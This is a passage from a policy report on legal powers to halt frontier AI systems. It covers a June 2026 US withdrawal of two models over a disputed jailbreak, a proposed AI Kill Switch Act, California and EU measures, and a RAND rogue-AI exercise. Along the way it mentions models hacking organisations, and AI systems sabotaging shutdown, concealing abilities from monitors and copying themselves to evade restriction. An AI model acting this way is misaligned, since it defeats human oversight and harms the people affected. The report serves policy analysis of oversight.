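Vermeer concludes that no existing tool is likely to be reliable against an AI system that has already spread worldwide, so preventing that situation matters most. He adds that his options look so drastic partly because he assumed one country would act alone, with no time to consult others. If governments and companies agreed on their roles before a crisis, he argues, they could respond with many rapid local and national measures at once, and do much less harm than a global shutdown would. RAND has begun to rehearse decisions in such a crisis. *Infinite Potential*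 (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise in which participants played senior US security officials facing a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

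## Who should be allowed to order an intervention, and on what evidence?

The responder can tell the bank to freeze the furniture maker's account because the furniture maker signed a contract that allows it. Stopping the deployment of an operator that never signed such a contract takes legal authority. Someone must have the right to give the order, someone with access to the machines or accounts must carry it out, and someone must answer for the damage if the order was a mistake. The US government gave an order of this kind in June 2026, under laws meant to control exports.

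### The June 2026 withdrawal

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department ordering it to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its newest and most powerful models. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the practical effect as a global kill switch.

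The dispute was about a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safety restrictions, and nobody had lost control of either model. David Sacks, the White House's former AI chief, said a trusted partner of both sides had found a jailbreak of Fable 5 that could help make a cyber weapon work. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. According to Sacks, the government asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Anthropic said the jailbreak was narrow and had turned up only a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and which other public models shared.

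The stop took hours to carry out and 18 days to lift. On 26 June the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted users, and on 30 June it removed the controls. Anthropic began restoring access the next day. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), a law firm's briefing, notes that Anthropic chose to work with the government rather than challenge the order in court.

The order took effect quickly because Anthropic obeyed it. The Commerce Department had no direct access to the models and could only tell Anthropic to use the company's controls. If Anthropic had refused, the department could have sought penalties, but the models might have stayed online in the meantime. The episode is therefore good evidence that a government can stop a cooperative developer within a day, but it doesn't show what would happen if a developer defied the order or an AI system resisted.

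The order's reach did not match the danger. It took the models away from people defending computer networks as well as from possible attackers, and CEPA, a Washington think tank, argues that this hurt the defenders. Rozenshtein says that barring foreign staff could exclude some researchers needed to fix the problem. Other companies' models with comparable hacking abilities stayed available, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict them.

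The legal basis was also uncertain, since the government didn't publish it. Rozenshtein thinks the department probably used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company immediately, without public consultation. The department had used such letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China. Export law fits a model's weights fairly well, but people who use a model over the internet never receive the weights, and it is much less clear that answering a foreign user's question is an export. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that many members thought the law didn't already cover it. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls the order an unprecedented use of export controls.

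Anthropic also had reason to doubt the government's motives. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk and barred defence contractors from dealing with it. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly cited the June order as proof that the Pentagon had been right. According to Techdirt, a federal court in California found in August that the Pentagon had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a fair process before acting.

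That ruling concerned a separate measure, so it doesn't show that the June order was political. In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis accepts that the order may have been disproportionate but rejects the idea that Washington was deliberately cutting off its European allies. But with no published standard for such orders, outsiders had no good way to tell a justified order from a vindictive one.

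### What the laws and bills provide

The main federal proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). PolicyRisk lists it as H.R. 9917, in committee (*AI Kill Switch Act*).

The bill covers AI systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing. Its duties fall on companies that operate such a system, offer it to others, and earn at least $500 million a year from it. These companies would have to be able to stop the model from answering, suspend particular users, and shut the system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to do so after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

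- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended behaviour that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage
- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend.

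The last of these is far looser than the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. Under the bill, an agent could arguably qualify by placing a single order for timber nobody wanted.

In another respect the trigger may be too narrow, because it excludes anything in "red-teaming or other structured testing". The four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations all began as structured tests, so a company could argue that the exclusion covers them.

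The bill would also have been of little use in the Brown University example. The mid-sized firm falls outside the definition because it keeps its agent for private use. The developer might be covered but can't stop the agent. The Secretary would update the definitions every year and would have to consider how developers make their weights available, so later rules might close this gap.

A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights and records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied, which officials would then check by audit, inspection or other means. The penalty for defying an order could reach $20 million a day, almost 15 times the average daily revenue of a company that takes in $500 million a year. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, it would be about 15% of a day's revenue, which a determined company might decide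 to pay. The Attorney General could also take the company to court.

Two other federal proposals, a bill from Representative Thomas Kean and Senate bill 5417, would also require kill switches. Feldgoise and colleagues point out that only some of the current proposals would let officials order a switch's use, so a law could require a company to install a switch but let the company decide when to use it.

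The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 18 September, gave a state agency until 16 November to advise on several changes to the law. One would require the most advanced models to have a kill switch that an independent organisation checks regularly. The order itself created no power to shut down a model. Newsom had vetoed a kill switch in 2024, according to Kuang's *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (2026).

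The recommendations in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), published on 18 November, go further by proposing that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) reports that the power would apply when a company refused to contain its own system. Developers would have to show that they could shut their models down, and to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours. The current limit is 15 days, which Lieu's bill would also allow.

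None of this is law yet. California's legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on "real shutdown authority". A proposed ballot initiative would instead give emergency powers to a commission. The California Legislative Analyst's Office describes the trigger for those powers as "imminent catastrophic harm", so the commission could act before the harm occurred, but only if the expected harm was catastrophic.

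EU law already in force gives authorities powers to intervene, but lawmakers designed them for regulating products. Article 93 of the AI Act lets the European Commission request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model where this is "necessary and appropriate". A company that ignores the request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If an AI system poses a risk and breaks the Act's rules, national authorities can require that it be fixed, withdrawn or recalled within 15 working days at most. An AI agent can break into a company in hours, so a deadline that may be reasonable for a faulty product already on sale could be too long.

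*You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) reported that the British government rejected calls for a kill switch in September 2026. The title comes from a remark about AI built in the United States, and a purely British switch would do little about a model that runs on American machines. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. That principle gives nobody the power to stop a particular system.

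| | Trigger | Who decides | Deadline | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department's letter, June 2026 | A disputed security flaw | Commerce Department | Immediate | Anthropic didn't go to court |
| Lieu's bill | A covered incident has occurred | Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting two other officials | Preserve records and confirm the stop "as soon as practicable" | To the Secretary within 48 hours; to a federal court within 60 days |
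| California's recommendations | An emergency in which the company won't act | The state | Immediate | For legislators to decide |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | A stop is "necessary and appropriate" | European Commission | None fixed | EU courts |
| EU AI Act, AI systems | The system poses a risk and breaks the rules | National authorities | 15 working days at most | National courts |

In every row, the company that receives the order also carries it out. These measures would let a government order a developer to use the switch it already has, the equivalent of a well's blowout preventer. None of them sets up a separate body with its own tested route to the deployment.

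### Acting without knowing who is responsible

Officials may have to decide before they know what they are dealing with. RAND tested this in its Robot Insurgency exercise, run four times over two months from spring 2025. Each run lasted two hours and needed no preparation. The players acted as senior members of the US National Security Council, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor. The tables in the report by Smith and colleagues show a total of 50 places across the four runs, 17 filled by current or former government officials and 33 by analysts.

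In the first round, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries reported similar attacks. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second round, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, were spreading worldwide and had begun taking over factories.

The players' first-round choices depended on whom they suspected. If they suspected China, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to prevent a Chinese move against Taiwan. If they suspected terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If they suspected a rogue AI, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks. They could hardly mobilise against China and ask for its close cooperation at the same time, so a wrong guess could have ruled out the right response.

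The players also looked for "no-regret" measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. In all four runs they wanted to shut down only the riskiest systems, but doubted that the government could. They had no list of what to disconnect first and little idea of the economic side effects. Because they were uncertain about further attacks, they leaned towards more aggressive action, even when it would be disruptive.

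The exercise shows what informed people ask for under pressure, but not whether those measures would work. It also can't show how likely a loss of control is, because RAND wrote the scenario to explore one. But the no-regret measures suggest that different interventions need different evidence. To isolate a data centre, officials need evidence that the attack is coming from that building, and they can act before they know whether a foreign government, a criminal or a faulty AI is behind it. Retaliating against a country requires evidence of who is responsible, which may take far longer to gather.

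### How sure is sure enough?

The evidence that officials need also depends on what a mistaken order would cost. Suppose an intervention costs *C* whether or not the alarm is real, and prevents harm *H* if it is. If *p* is the probability that the alarm is real, intervening is worthwhile when

p × H > C, or p > C / H

For the furniture maker, suppose a runaway agent would waste 20,000 euros if nobody intervened. The intervention costs in this table are invented.

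| Intervention | Cost (euros) | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| Hold payments for an hour | 100 | 0.5% |
| Stop the agent for a day | 2,000 | 10% |
| Stop the agent for a week | 14,000 | 70% |

A single alarm rarely justifies the stronger measures, because real emergencies are rare. Suppose a monitor watches 10,000 deployments, of which one has gone wrong. It detects 90% of real faults and wrongly flags 1% of healthy deployments, so it raises about 100 false alarms. The chance that any one alarm is real is then

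0.9 / (0.9 + 100) ≈ 0.9%

This probability is enough to justify holding payments for an hour but not stopping the agent. If a second, independent check with the same error rates also raises an alarm, the probability rises to 0.81 / (0.81 + 1), or about 45%. The responder could then justify stopping the agent for a day, but not for a week. If the two checks tend to make the same mistakes, the probability would be lower.

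The rule becomes dangerous when the possible harm is enormous. If officials believe that an AI system could do $1 trillion of damage and that withdrawing it would cost $1 billion, a one-in-a-thousand chance of that damage is enough to justify withdrawal. An official who wanted to punish a company could justify almost any order by exaggerating the harm. This is a good reason for a law to list specific events as triggers, even though a fixed list will miss some dangers.

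Officials also need evidence from someone other than the company they may have to stop. RAND's players noted that the government would have little direct information about the AI's behaviour and would depend on the owners of the affected networks. Independent auditors could help, but AI companies choose and pay them. Rif Saurous of the evaluator METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so they keep getting work. California's panel suggested that the state might assign auditors instead.

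The harm from a stop is often hardest to judge when it falls on people who had no part in the incident. A hospital may use software built on a model without knowing which developer supplies it. If an order stops that model, the hospital could lose its medicine ordering because of something an unrelated customer's agent did. Lieu's bill requires the Secretary to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the general rules. For an actual order, it requires only that the action be proportionate to the incident. The developer would have to warn its users as soon as practicable, which could be after the model had stopped.

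Under the bill, the Secretary could consider requiring developers to be able to move customers to a backup or to an earlier version of the model. An earlier version might have the same fault, but if it doesn't, the hospital could keep working while the developer repairs the new one.

### Should the power exist before the emergency?

Rep. Ted Lieu argues for a standing power because he says the emergencies have already begun, with advanced models hacking companies without authorisation (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). Malo Bourgon, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a broader argument in testimony to Canadian legislators (openparliament.ca). He said that governments could build an off-switch without having to use it. They would prepare the technical, institutional and legal means to restrict AI, and could then act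 if they found the political will.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also called for such a power two days before the Commerce Department's letter arrived. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that Amodei wanted compulsory outside testing for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. He argued that the government should be able to block a model if testing showed unacceptable risks, but wanted protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

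Critics object to both the switch and the people who would control it. An opinion article in CyberScoop warns that compulsory shutdown controls could give attackers a new way in. It compares the controls to the Clipper Chip, a US government encryption chip from the 1990s that gave officials a built-in way to read messages. It recommends that Congress instead require adversarial testing and stronger security, and make clear who is liable for harm. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) argues that a compulsory switch would itself bring about a disaster.

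CyberScoop's alternatives are worth having, but they work before or after an incident. Testing reduces the number of dangerous deployments, and liability compensates some victims. California's attorney general is already suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. None of this stops a system that is doing harm now, and the company running it may have decided that it can afford the lawsuits.

*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier with Lisa Klaassen, 2026) makes the more precise criticism that lawmakers want kill switches but leave it dangerously unclear who would use them, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. Lieu's bill makes clear who would use them, because it names the Secretary. It only partly settles what could be shut off, since an order can reach a large developer but not a smaller firm with its own copy of the model. It is weakest on when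 a shutdown would be justified, because almost any unintended goal might count as a loss of control.

These are strong reasons to rewrite the bill, but weaker reasons to have no law at all. In June the government acted without a purpose-built power, using export rules that fitted the case badly and evidence it didn't publish. In a real emergency, officials would probably improvise again. Congress can attach conditions to a power it creates beforehand, but an improvised power comes only with the conditions its original purpose required.

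Political abuse remains the most serious objection, because a standing power would be available to every future government. Lieu's bill offers limited protection. The Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but neither could veto the order, and all three serve the same president. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the official who gave the order would decide the request. The order would stay in force meanwhile, and the request would fail automatically if the Secretary didn't reply within five days. The company could then go to the federal appeals court in Washington, but the bill sets no date by which the court must rule. A customer such as the hospital would have no right of appeal under the bill.

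Courts can correct an abuse, but they may be slow. In the Pentagon case, Anthropic had won a temporary block by late March, but the final ruling didn't come until August. A model kept offline for five months awaiting a final ruling might have few customers left.

### Limits on the power

Longer procedures before an order would reduce abuse but give a runaway system more time. If the system is copying itself, an hour's delay can decide whether responders keep up with the growing number of copies. The better approach is to let officials issue short orders quickly, and to require more evidence and approvals for longer or broader ones.

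Lieu's bill lists measures from slowing a model down to shutting it off. Starting with the mildest measure limits the harm from a false alarm, but an agent that detects the restriction might copy itself before officials order a stronger one. Officials should be able to order a full stop immediately when there are signs that the system is spreading or hiding.

Suppose that two people must approve an intervention, and that each wrongly accepts 10% of unjustified requests and wrongly refuses 10% of justified ones. If their mistakes are independent, only 1% of unjustified requests are approved, but 19% of justified ones are refused, almost twice as many as with one approver. One way to reduce these failures is to let a single official order a 24-hour stop and require a second approval to extend it. The second approver should be someone the president can't dismiss, such as a judge, and should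 see the evidence itself, not just the first official's briefing.

Lieu's bill puts no time limit on an order. If orders expired after, say, 72 hours, the government would need new evidence to extend one, and the company wouldn't be left to prove its innocence. But if an order simply lapsed, the system could restart before anyone had repaired it. A milder restriction could replace the order instead, such as letting only vetted customers use the model, as the Commerce Department did with Mythos 5 in late June. Full service would return once outside testers confirmed the repair or the government failed to justify the remaining restriction in court.

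**Drills.** RAND's players wanted a detailed response plan and said the United States didn't have one. Lieu's bill would require companies to maintain the ability to shut a model down, but doesn't mention rehearsing a shutdown. California's panel would require them to demonstrate that ability. A useful drill would also include the people who depend on the model. If a hospital practised ordering medicines by hand for a day, it would learn whether it could cope without the model, and officials could better estimate how much disruption a stop would cause.

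Under Lieu's bill, the Secretary would have to report each order to Congress, but nobody would have to compensate the developer or its customers for losses from a mistaken one. Officials might then stop deployments too readily, since they would expect far more blame for failing to prevent a disaster than for a company's lost sales. Using public funds to compensate those harmed by mistaken orders would partly correct this, though the prospect of a very large payout might also make officials hesitate in a real emergency. A cap on payments would help, as would a rule that a company gets nothing if its own false or missing records caused the mistake.

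Someone independent would still have to decide which orders were wrongful, and the June order shows how hard that could be. A security firm that lost its tools for 18 days would have had a reasonable claim if the order was a mistake. But the government and Anthropic disagreed about how dangerous the jailbreak was, and no judge had to settle the question because Anthropic never challenged the order in court.
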